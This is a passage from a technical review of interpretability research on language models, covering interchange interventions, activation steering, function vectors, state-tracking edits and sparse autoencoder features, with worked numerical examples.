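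Other accounts replace the carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models use a separate circuit for each digit position. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes a continuous "carry potential", which the model rounds down to get the carry. For 47 + 28, the potential would be 1.5 and the carry 1. A carry of 1 could then come from any of several potentials, from 1.0 when the units add up to 10 to 1.8 when they add up to 18. If the rounding is noisy, a potential of 1.0 is more likely than a higher one to be misread as no carry, so the effect of setting the carry to 1 would depend on which potential was used.

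A network that adds on circles may not need a carry, because the position of 75 on a circle of 100 determines both digits.

### What IIA leaves uninspected

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the output the simpler model predicts after an intervention, not the variables and equations that produce that output. DAS and related methods nevertheless require the analyst to write out a complete algorithm, run it to get the predicted answers, and train on those answers.

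For patches between month questions, the circular and base-ten models of month addition predict the same answers, so DAS would have the same training data whichever model the analyst believed. A high IIA would support both equally. Feucht and colleagues could distinguish the models only by patching into a different task.

Muratore and Mathis propose that the analyst declare the answers directly. Their "semantic program" has two parts:

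- a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable
- a rule for how an intervention should move the model between those answers.

In their multiple-choice example, the prompt states that coconuts are brown and asks what colour they are. It offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The variable is the position of the right option, so the list is X, C, P, A. Suppose the model gives C a probability of .70 and each of the other labels .05. The declared mass, which is the total probability of the listed answers, is

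Z = .70 + 3 × .05 = .85

Dividing each probability by the mass gives the model's "reading" of the variable. The second entry is .70/.85 = .82 and the other three are each .05/.85 = .06, so the reading is (.06, .82, .06, .06).

The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and the fourth option is correct. Suppose its reading is (.06, .06, .06, .82). Under the simplest rule, the edited model should have the same reading as the source. If a subspace holds the position, patching it should make the model answer the coconut question with A, that question's fourth label, rather than D, the source's fourth label. The analyst can write this program without knowing the right answer to either question, because the readings come from the unedited model. The analyst then uses training to find a subspace that produces the target readings. Muratore and Mathis allow only linear maps, since unrestricted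 ones could fit almost any algorithm.

A reading can be correct even if the model gives none of the listed answers. If an edit cut all four probabilities to a tenth of their values, the reading would stay the same, but the mass would fall to .085 and the model would probably give some other answer. The training objective can therefore also reward a high mass.

For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 (with the carry) and 65 (without it). The analyst has to solve the sum to write this list, so the method saves less work here. The two answers differ only in their tens digit, so the program describes that digit just as well as the carry.

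### Benchmark results

The table compares the method with published DAS results on the *MIB* benchmark, giving the IIA at the best layer as a percentage. Gemma 2 2B is a small open model from Google, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Variable | Model | Declared answers | DAS | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, simple questions | Gemma 2 2B | 92 | 93 | 33 |
| Option position, simple questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 91 | 33 |
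| Option position, ARC | Gemma 2 2B | 89 | 88 | 33 |
| Option position, ARC | Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 84 | 33 |
| Carry | Gemma 2 2B | 46 | 35 | 26 |
| Carry | Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 65 | 26 |

The published DAS runs used less data and training. When Muratore and Mathis matched both on the simple questions, the two methods performed about equally well. On questions about cities, their method did worse than DAS for all the variables and models they tested.

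Training on the model's own readings helped where the model was wrong. In 111 ARC pairs, Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. Patching transferred its wrong answer in 86 per cent of these pairs when Muratore and Mathis had trained the subspace on the model's readings, and in 72 per cent when they had trained it on the correct answers. They argue that a correct answer describes the task, whereas a patch is meant to test the model's state.

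An analyst can also use the list of answers to request a reading without a source prompt. A trained controller compares the requested reading with the current one and converts the difference into an edit within the subspace. On the simple multiple-choice questions, Gemma gave the requested answer for 94.8 per cent of held-out requests. With the same controller, the rate was 81.7 per cent in a subspace from DAS and 34.2 per cent in a random one. For the carry, the rate was only 63.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 50.8 per cent for patching from a real prompt.

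### A fixed target and many edits

Declaring the answers makes the target of an intervention well defined, but not the intervention itself. The multiple-choice subspace has 16 dimensions, while a reading over four options has only three free numbers, because its entries must sum to 1. If the reading depended roughly linearly on the activation, about 13 dimensions could change without affecting it. The trained controller does supply a realisation rule, since it selects one edit for each prompt and request, but that rule comes from the optimiser rather than the declaration. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that other subspaces might satisfy the same program, and that an edit might work through an unrelated pathway, as Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

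The carry experiments show that the choice of edit matters. They compared two trained versions with the same two declared answers for each sum. One ignored the declared mass and the other rewarded it.

| Version | Requested sum more probable than the other listed sum | Model actually gives the requested sum | Declared mass kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores mass | 93.2% | 63.7% | .291 |
| Rewards mass | 77.3% | 75.0% | .661 |

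An analyst could describe both versions as "setting the carry". The first is better at changing which listed sum the model ranks highest, but the model then often outputs a number not on the list.

A declaration can separate rival variables only if it includes a case where their predictions differ. An analyst who listed the twelve months would write the same program for the circular model and the base-ten model. To separate them, the analyst would need a program for ordinary sums that lists both 6 and 18, and would need to have both models in mind to think of it.

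## A model's running state: editing it compared with steering the answer

Two edits can produce the same declared answer even if one changes a value that the model later uses and the other only makes the answer more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tries to tell these apart by editing a variable with a known update rule. If the edit has changed the variable, the model should apply the next step of the rule to the new value.

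### A state that depends on the order of moves

The researchers fine-tuned language models with seven billion parameters to follow a list of moves and write down the current state after each one. Each state has two visible bits, which depend only on how often each move occurs, and one hidden bit, which also depends on the order of the moves. The model writes down all three, so "hidden" means only that counting the moves is not enough to determine the bit.

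The task has two versions, which take their rules from two mathematical groups with eight elements, the quaternion group Q8 and the dihedral group D8. There are four moves. With a suitable labelling of the states, two of the moves in Q8 work as follows:

- Move a flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- Move b flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if exactly one visible bit was 1.

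Suppose the visible bits start at 00 and the hidden bit at 0. Move a changes the visible bits to 10 and leaves the hidden bit at 0. Move b then changes the visible bits to 11 and the hidden bit to 1. In the opposite order, b gives 01 and a then gives 11, and the hidden bit stays at 0 throughout.

Suppose the model has made move a and then move b, and has written 11 with hidden bit 1. An edit changes the internal value of the hidden bit to 0 but leaves the written text unchanged. The table shows what should follow.

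| Hidden bit the model uses | Result if the next move is a | Result if the next move is b |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as written | 01, hidden bit 0 | 10, hidden bit 1 |
| 0, after the edit | 01, hidden bit 1 | 10, hidden bit 0 |

After a successful edit, the next hidden bit should be 1 if the next move is a and 0 if it is b. An edit that pushed the model towards one fixed answer could not produce both results.

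### Editing the hidden bit

Shih and colleagues edited the activation at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, at the position where the model has just written the hidden bit. From separate data, they calculated the average activation μ(s) for each state s, and used the differences between states with opposite hidden bits to find a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call the register. If s′ is the same state as s with its hidden bit flipped, the edit changes the activation h to

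h + P(μ(s′) − μ(s))

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the register. This is a rank-16 edit, which means that it can change the activation along at most 16 independent directions.

After a rank-16 edit, the next hidden bit matched the move applied to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases in Q8 and 91 per cent in D8. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or outside the register, produced a match in only about 2 per cent. Replacing the whole activation did no better than the rank-16 edit. The activation has 3,584 dimensions, but a one-dimensional edit was enough for the full effect in Q8 and a two-dimensional edit was enough in D8.

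The edit worked only in models trained to write down each state. In the original model, and in one trained only on final answers, agreement stayed at chance. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited position in all three models, because the text at that position is the bit itself. The probe's success therefore did not predict whether a model used the bit.

Two controls test whether the edit changes the model's running state or only steers its answer. One of them, the move-swap control, keeps the edited state but changes the next move, using cases where the original and new moves should give different hidden bits. The model gave the bit that fits the new move more often than the bit that fits the original move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

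The conflicting-continuation control inserts an activation from another sequence in which the edited state actually occurred. The researchers chose sequences whose next hidden bit differs from the one the current move should produce. The model gave the bit the current move should produce in 80 per cent of Q8 cases and 90 per cent of D8 cases, and the other sequence's bit in the rest.

The main result and both controls also held in Mistral-7B. Agreement was 93 per cent in Q8 and 94 per cent in D8, and the gaps in the controls were between 84 and 89 points.

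These results rule out a fixed answer, which would match the edited state only about half the time. But the controls are less independent than they seem, because the hidden bit has only two values. If the model outputs the other sequence's bit, that bit is also the answer it would have given without the edit, so copying the bit looks the same as ignoring the edit.

Flipping the hidden bit before any move also flips it afterwards, as the table shows. The tests therefore cannot show whether the model applied the move to the edited state or the edit just reversed the original answer. Editing a visible bit would be more informative. In Q8, changing 10 to 11 should alter the next hidden bit if the move is b but not if it is a.

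Blocking connections gives further evidence that later layers use the edited value. In Q8, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the place where the model predicts the next one, removed 94 per cent of the effect. In D8, no single connection was responsible, but blocking four together removed 69 per cent.

In the main tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the model wrote its own states, agreement was 90 per cent in D8 but 66 per cent in Q8, below the 70 per cent threshold they had set in advance. The final answer followed the edited state in 85 per cent of cases in D8 and 72 per cent in Q8. This persistence is weaker evidence than the result at the first step, because the model can read a changed bit from its own text after writing it.

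### Steering towards the same next state

Shih and colleagues compared the register edit with a popular form of steering, the function vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced these vectors to make a model perform a task without being shown valid examples. They build one in four steps:

1. Give the model prompts with several examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and average each attention head's output at the last position.
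2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert one head's average output at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Select the heads with the largest effects across tasks and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

In the language model GPT-J, adding the vector built from ten heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent on shuffled prompts, and from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent on prompts with no examples. These scores measure only whether the model's answers are right, so they don't establish that the vector sets a variable for the task.

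For Q8, vectors from demonstration prompts worked poorly, so Shih and colleagues used head outputs from written sequences of states. For each visible value, they took the difference between the selected heads' average outputs for the two hidden bits. They added eight times this difference at the same layer and position as the register edit. This produced the target next state in 64.3 per cent of held-out cases, against 80 per cent for the register edit.

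The two edits differed in size and direction. The steering edit was 2.19 times as large as the register edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Only 5.7 to 13.4 per cent of the steering edit's squared length lay in the register. Shih and colleagues conclude that the steering vector does not simply write to the register. They acknowledge that later layers may convert it into a change to the register, or that it may act on another representation of the state.

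It is also possible that the steering edit often flips the bit simply because part of it points along the register edit. That part is roughly 2.19 × 0.254 = 0.56 times as long as the register edit. Since the register edit moves the activation from the average for one value of the hidden bit to the average for the other, 0.56 of it reaches just past the midpoint. If later layers switch from one value to the other near the midpoint, that part alone could be enough. Removing it from the steering vector would show whether the rest has any effect.

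Shih and colleagues also don't report a move-swap test for the steering vector. The comparison therefore shows that two quite different edits can have similar success rates, but not whether the steering edit changes the state.

Other work finds different vectors with similar effects. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a second method to select heads for function vectors. For one language task, the two methods selected ten heads each but had only two in common. Success rates on that task ranged from 0.27 to 0.40 across four ways of building the vector.

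Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a general argument that, for small edits, adding a disconnected direction to a steering vector v barely changes the vector's effect. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the output which of the two vectors is the model's own representation.

Their experiments support this less well. They added random vectors at right angles to v and found little difference in how automatic classifiers scored traits such as politeness. They also compared each v with the direction of greatest variation in the activations and again found similar scores. But that direction has no natural sign, and reversing it should reverse its effect. The similar scores might therefore mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

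### Comparing steering with natural activations

A function vector might work by recreating the activation the model would have on a prompt with correct examples. Shih and colleagues tested this with two tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. They started from prompts with shuffled examples and measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

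As a reference, they replaced the activation at the last position with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The model then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives the effects of other edits as a percentage of the effect of this replacement.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
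| Function vector | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector, reduced to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural change, enlarged to the size of the function vector | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Another task's function vector, same size | 66.5% | −2.8% |
| Random vector, same size | 17.5% | −31.6% |

Inserting the natural activation at one layer had almost no effect. The function vector worked only when it was far larger than the natural change between the two prompts, 77 times as large in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Its direction mattered in Llama, but in Qwen another task's vector worked at least as well. A researcher who described the Qwen edit as "setting the task to past tense" would have to explain why a different task's vector had the same effect.

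The failure of the one-layer patch is less surprising given that the researchers patched and steered after layers 7 and 8, before the model computes the head outputs that make up the vector. The selected heads are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. Steering may therefore supply early, and in exaggerated form, something the model normally produces later. Patching just after the selected heads would test this better.

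Two more experiments narrow down what the vectors do. In the first, the researchers added the vector and subtracted it at a later layer. Its task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until about layer 22 in Qwen or 18 in Llama, so the models did not quickly turn the vector into a separate representation of the task. In the second, they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited models usually followed the swap, but the steering effect did not, so the vector does not act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

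In the main comparison, Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The difference between Qwen and Llama may therefore come from the task rather than the model. The patch also changed only the last position, which doesn't rule out that the model represents the task at other positions or across several layers.

### The test by later use

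These experiments suggest that we count an edit as setting a concept if later computation uses the new value as that concept. In the state-tracking task, this means that the model applies the next move to the edited state. Feucht and colleagues used the same idea when they patched from month questions into ordinary sums.

The criterion applies to an edit, not to a concept variable alone. Many edits could set the hidden bit to 0, and some might pass the test while others fail. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a claim becomes impossible to refute if the analyst chooses which edits to permit by whether they pass. Shih and colleagues avoid this by fixing the register and the update rule before the final test. Their edit could still have failed, and it did in the models that had not learned to write down each state.

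An earlier example comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or the board. They then edited its activations so that a probe decoded a different colour for one disc. The rules determine which moves are legal on the edited board, so one edit has to change a whole set of predictions correctly.

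Judged by the rules of the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The edit therefore also worked outside the natural distribution, where an edit may take effect through a pathway the network does not normally use.

The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after a single edit, presumably because the network could still work it out from the list of moves. A test can therefore fail because the model recomputed the value, even if the edit initially changed it.

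The choice of variable also affected what researchers found in Othello-GPT. Linear probes for black and white discs had error rates above 20 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. With these labels, the board was represented linearly, and simple vector addition could control the network's moves.

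Counting has an even simpler update rule, since each new item adds one. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six models to count identical items. A linear probe could read the count at the last position, but changing the count there almost never affected the answer. They then replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with activations from a sequence with a different count, and let the model continue with new items. In three models, the answer equalled the inserted count plus the number of new items in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases.

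The same method partly worked for tracking objects as they swap places. In one model, the edit moved the reported locations towards the inserted state in 28 to 59 per cent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 per cent for a control edit. But when the model could write out its reasoning before answering, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. The model used the edited state for immediate answers, but that state lost its influence once the model had another way to find the answer.

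### When nobody knows the update rule

Most concepts, such as sentiment and honesty, have no exact update rule. An analyst can still list several tasks where the model's answers should depend on the concept, and check whether one edit changes the answers appropriately in all of them. For example, a vector for "opposite" should work whether the examples are in English, in French or in multiple-choice format.

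Function vectors often fail this test. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that open-ended and multiple-choice prompts gave nearly perpendicular vectors for the same concept. They added vectors for "opposite" to Llama 3.1 70B on an English prompt ending in "salty". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

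The researchers also selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 or 35 points, depending on the format of the examples. In all four models they studied, the five most consistent heads and the five with the strongest effects on answers did not overlap. The consistent vectors usually had weaker effects, so the edit with the highest success rate would often be one that mixes the concept with the format.

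Another approach is to look for representations that many later processes can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds a direction for each word by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change in the activation affects the model's tendency to output that word now or later. An edit can swap the activation's coordinates along two such directions and leave the part at right angles to both unchanged. This gives the edit a definite realisation rule, and an analyst can check whether the answers to different questions about the concept all change with the swap.

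In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) define when two activations are equivalent without requiring the analyst to name a concept. They record the activation after the first part of a prompt, continue the prompt with many different operations, and compare the resulting probabilities of possible answers. Two activations count as equivalent if they lead to similar probabilities under all the operations. For example, two states of a computer program are not equivalent if they give the same value for a variable now but different values after the next instruction. This extends the idea behind causal feature learning from a single outcome to a range of later uses.

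They then compressed the activations of two language models into short codes. One code shared by all operations preserved the models' later answers about as well as separate codes for each operation, while giving a more compact description. Inserting a shared code from another prompt produced the intended change in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for separate codes.

But the compression lost a good deal of information. The answers from the original and reconstructed activations differed by about 0.33 to 0.34 on average, on a measure whose maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the units. The method also wrongly reported a shared code in one of twelve small networks that the researchers had built without one.

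Ma and colleagues point out that a new operation may distinguish between activations that had seemed equivalent. An edit that passes every test on the list may therefore fail a new one. Which tests belong on the list also depends on what the analyst means by the concept. Someone who edits "sentiment" has to decide whether the change should affect only the tone of the next sentence, or also the model's summary of the text and its guess at the reviewer's star rating.

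## Concepts spread over several learned features

A researcher who wants to change the sentiment of a model's output often looks for a sentiment feature in a sparse autoencoder and increases its activation. This works as intended only if the concept has a single dedicated feature. But one concept can be spread over several features, and the number depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

### Why features split and combine

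Researchers choose the number of features, called the dictionary size, before training. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier autoencoder with one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger autoencoder instead had three features, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64, an example of what is known as feature splitting.

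Larger autoencoders also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues explain this with colours and shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length 1, so a red circle gives the activation red + circle. An autoencoder with six features can use one for each colour and shape, and a red circle then activates two features with a value of 1 each. An autoencoder with nine features can use one for each combination. Its "red circle" feature points along (red + circle)/√2 and needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, to reproduce the same activation.

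Both autoencoders reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sum of the feature values, which training penalises, is 2 with separate features and 1.41 with combined ones. Training therefore favours the combined features, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other features increased the error because they repeated information it already had, and some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's features.

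The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five in 73 per cent of 1,000 cases. However, the components explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions.

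Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size for a sparse autoencoder gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task. An analyst who chooses a size therefore influences the choice of variables before looking at any feature.

### What "turn this feature up" leaves open

In the colour example, an analyst might want to turn up "blue" on an activation for a red circle. The table shows four edits that all raise the activation's component along the blue direction from 0 to 1.

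| Autoencoder | Edit | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|
| Six features | Raise "blue" by 1 | red + circle + blue |
| Nine features | Raise "blue square" by 1.41 | red + circle + blue + square |
| Nine features | Raise all three blue features by 0.47 | red + circle + blue + a third of each shape |
| Nine features | Replace "red circle" with "blue circle" | blue + circle |

Only the last edit gives the activation of a blue circle, and it works only on red circles. A red square would need a different pair of features. With six features, the analyst could make any red shape blue by turning "red" down and "blue" up.

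The instruction "turn up blue" therefore leaves open which features should change and what should happen to the shape.

### Does changing one feature leave other concepts alone?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar, which gave them exact labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of autoencoder on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

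The features looked well separated when judged only by what they predicted, because most predicted one concept and not the others. But each concept was spread over many features, and adding more features to a probe generally made little difference only after about ten.

For the intervention, the researchers took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and clamped it at five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. Two scores summarise the results:

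- Selectivity is the change in the target value divided by the total size of the changes in all values of the other three concepts.
- Independence is the same change divided by the total size of the changes in the target when the researchers turn up the other concepts' features instead.

A selectivity of 1 means that the unintended changes add up to as much as the intended one. The table gives average scores for autoencoders trained on sentences in which the concepts were almost uncorrelated. ReLU autoencoders are the standard kind, Top-K autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest feature values, and sparse shift autoencoders learn from differences between pairs of texts.

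| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The average selectivities also stayed below 1 when positive sentiment and science had a correlation of 0.9 in the training sentences, although some individual features had selectivities of up to 1.29.

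A low selectivity score can make the side effects look larger than they are, because the score adds up changes in seven to nine other values. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average unintended change is between 38 and 49 per cent of the intended one. Clamping a feature at five times its maximum also takes the activation well outside the natural distribution, which may itself cause some of the side effects. The researchers changed only one feature per concept, although each concept was spread over about ten.

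When Mueller and colleagues turned up two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interference between features. Suppose feature A raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while feature B raises positive sentiment by 1 and past tense by 2. Turning up both raises each concept by 3, so the effects add perfectly even though neither feature is selective.

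If these additive effects also scale with the size of the edit and reverse with its sign, an analyst could raise sentiment by 1 without changing tense by raising A by two thirds of a unit and lowering B by one third. The experiment did not test such combinations, but they show how a group of features might control a concept that no single feature controls cleanly.

### Treating the block as the variable

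When several features together represent a concept, an analyst can edit them as a single block. But two models trained on the same data may arrange the coordinates inside a block differently. Under certain assumptions, some methods provably recover each block but leave its internal coordinates undetermined, a property known as block identifiability.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether interventions on concepts keep their meaning when the coordinates change. They study causal abstractions in which each concept is a function of its own block, and setting a whole block counts as setting its concept. They prove that two kinds of change, made one after the other, preserve every abstraction built on those blocks:

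1. an invertible change of coordinates within each block
2. a compatible reordering of the coordinates, which means that a coordinate can move only to a place that allows the same values.

The analyst has to track where each block's coordinates went. This is the largest class of changes with such a guarantee, because any change outside it breaks at least one abstraction.

A small example shows what goes wrong when a change mixes blocks. Let X1 and X2 be two bits, each forming its own block and representing its own concept. The new coordinates are

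Y1 = X1 XOR X2

Y2 = X2

where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. No information is lost, because X1 = Y1 XOR Y2. The table shows the effect of do(X1 = 0) in both systems.

| (X1, X2) before | (X1, X2) after | (Y1, Y2) before | (Y1, Y2) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

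In the original coordinates, the intervention sets X1 to 0 in every row. In the new coordinates, the same intervention copies the value of Y2 into Y1, so Y1 is 0 in two rows and 1 in the others. Conversely, an analyst who set Y1 to 0 would make X1 equal to X2 in every row.

The two descriptions still make the same predictions if "copy Y2 into Y1" counts as an intervention. But the concepts no longer have separate blocks, because the first now depends on Y1 and Y2, and the second also depends on Y2.

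A change that mixes blocks can leave some abstractions intact. Suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two, and each concept encodes only whether the two bits in its block differ. XORing the third bit into both the first and the second mixes the blocks, but it flips both bits of the first block or neither, so whether they differ stays the same. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every mixing change breaks at least one abstraction by using the abstraction that keeps the complete value of each block, where nothing can cancel in this way.

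The theorem also takes the blocks as given, and an autoencoder may not have suitable ones. In the nine-feature example, an analyst needs the features for all nine combinations to read either the colour or the shape, so the features cannot be divided into one block for colour and another for shape.

### Choosing a state within the block

Even if a concept has its own block of features, many states of the block can represent the same concept value. If the abstraction is exact, these states all have the same effect on the other concepts in the simpler model. They can still have different effects on anything that model leaves out, so an edit needs a realisation rule to choose among them.

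Zaghw and colleagues choose the state closest to the current one. Suppose the concept value is w·x + b, where x is the block's current state and w and b are fixed. To reach the target value s, their rule changes x to

x + [(s − w·x − b) / ‖w‖²] w

For example, let the concept value be x1 + 2x2. The block is in state (1, 1), so the value is 3. The target is 8, and the rule gives (2, 3), since 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. The states (6, 1) and (1, 3.5) also reach the target, and each changes only one coordinate, but they are further from (1, 1).

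The nearest-point rule is the right-angle rule applied within a block, so it also depends on scale. If another model stored x2 at twice the size, the concept would keep its meaning by the theorem, but the nearest-point rule would select a different state, equivalent to (3.5, 2.25) in the original coordinates.

Zaghw and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the rule in one reference model and then translating the chosen state into the other models.

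### Transferring edits between models

To try this out, they generated artificial data from four independent numbers, s1, u1, s2 and u2. The two concepts were s1 and s2, while u1 and u2 represented details that the simpler model leaves out. Each observation was the sum of one nonlinear function of s1 and u1 and another of s2 and u2. The researchers trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, all with two blocks of two coordinates. The edits then took four steps:

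1. Use labelled examples to find which reference block represents which concept, and fit a linear formula for the concept value.
2. Run the same observations through the reference and another autoencoder, and fit a linear translation between matching blocks.
3. Choose a new value for one concept, find the nearest suitable state in the reference block, and translate it into the other autoencoder.
4. Decode the edited state and compare it with the observation that the known data-generating formula gives when only that concept changes.

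Four of the ten extra autoencoders met the threshold for accurate reconstruction, an error of at most 0.01, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average observation. The researchers excluded the other six, which had errors of about 0.10, before testing any edits. After an edit, the error was about 0.007 in the reference model and at most 0.012 in the four that received transferred edits. Those four had reconstruction errors of about 0.008 without any edit, so the transfer added little error.

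The low errors also mean that the edits left u1 and u2 almost unchanged, although the rule used no information about them. An edit perpendicular to the states that share a concept value leaves u unchanged only if s and u vary along perpendicular directions in the block. This must have been roughly true of the reference model, but the theorem does not guarantee it in general.

The experiment favoured the method in other ways. The autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data, labels were available for both concepts, and the number and size of the blocks were correct from the start. Zaghw and colleagues describe it as an approximate illustration, since the learned models need not form an exact abstraction. The theorem covers only deterministic models and interventions that set complete blocks. It does not show how to find the features that make up "sentiment" in a language model.

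### Saying what a claim covers

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues propose that every interpretability claim should specify three things:

- the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question
- the intervention class, the manipulations that the claim is about
- the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart.

They illustrate why this is needed with a model's refusal of harmful requests. Three questions about refusal sound similar but need different evidence, and their answers support different conclusions.

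| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Does an activation predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new attacks |
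| On one prompt where the model gave harmful help, would a certain edit have made it refuse? | The edit would have worked on that run | The edit would work on other prompts |

For the second question, the estimand might be the average change in the probability of refusal over a stated set of prompts. The intervention class might be adding multiples of one vector at one layer. The equivalence class might include both "the vector represents refusal" and "the vector represents danger, which makes the model refuse", because both predict more refusals. Testing whether the vector also changes the model's answer to "is this request dangerous?" could help distinguish the two.

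Joshi and colleagues regard the third kind of question as the hardest to answer, but it can be easy when it concerns an exact edit to a network, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit. It is hard when it concerns a concept, as in "would the model have refused if it had recognised the danger?" Many edits could count as recognising the danger, and some might lead to refusal while others do not. Researchers can specify which edits their claim covers by naming the intervention class.

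The task also affects how precisely an analyst must identify the features. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require identifying only the right block of features, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual features within it. Features that mix several concepts can be enough for a yes-or-no classifier if a linear formula can separate the concepts.

### When paired texts can separate concepts

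Sparse shift autoencoders show what a guarantee about individual features requires. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train them on the differences between the activations for pairs of texts. The texts in a pair may differ in several concepts, and nobody has to label which ones. The autoencoder is trained to account for each difference by changing as few features as possible.

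Their proof assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts and that no concept's direction is a combination of the others'. The main requirement on the data is that, for any two concepts that vary, some pairs of texts differ in the first but not the second, and others the reverse. The sizes of these differences must also vary continuously. If training fully succeeds, each feature matches one concept, though the features' scale and order may differ from those of the concepts.

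The pairs can each change more than one concept. For sentiment, topic and tense, it is enough to have some pairs that change sentiment and topic, some that change topic and tense, and some that change sentiment and tense. Each concept then stays fixed in some pairs while the other two change.

The guarantee fails if sentiment and topic always change together. Suppose sentiment changes by a and topic by b. One autoencoder could record the two changes as (a, b), and another as (a + b, a − b). Both normally need two non-zero numbers, so a preference for fewer changes doesn't favour either. If only sentiment changes in some pairs, the first autoencoder records (a, 0) for those pairs and the second records (a, a). The first is then sparser, so training favours it.

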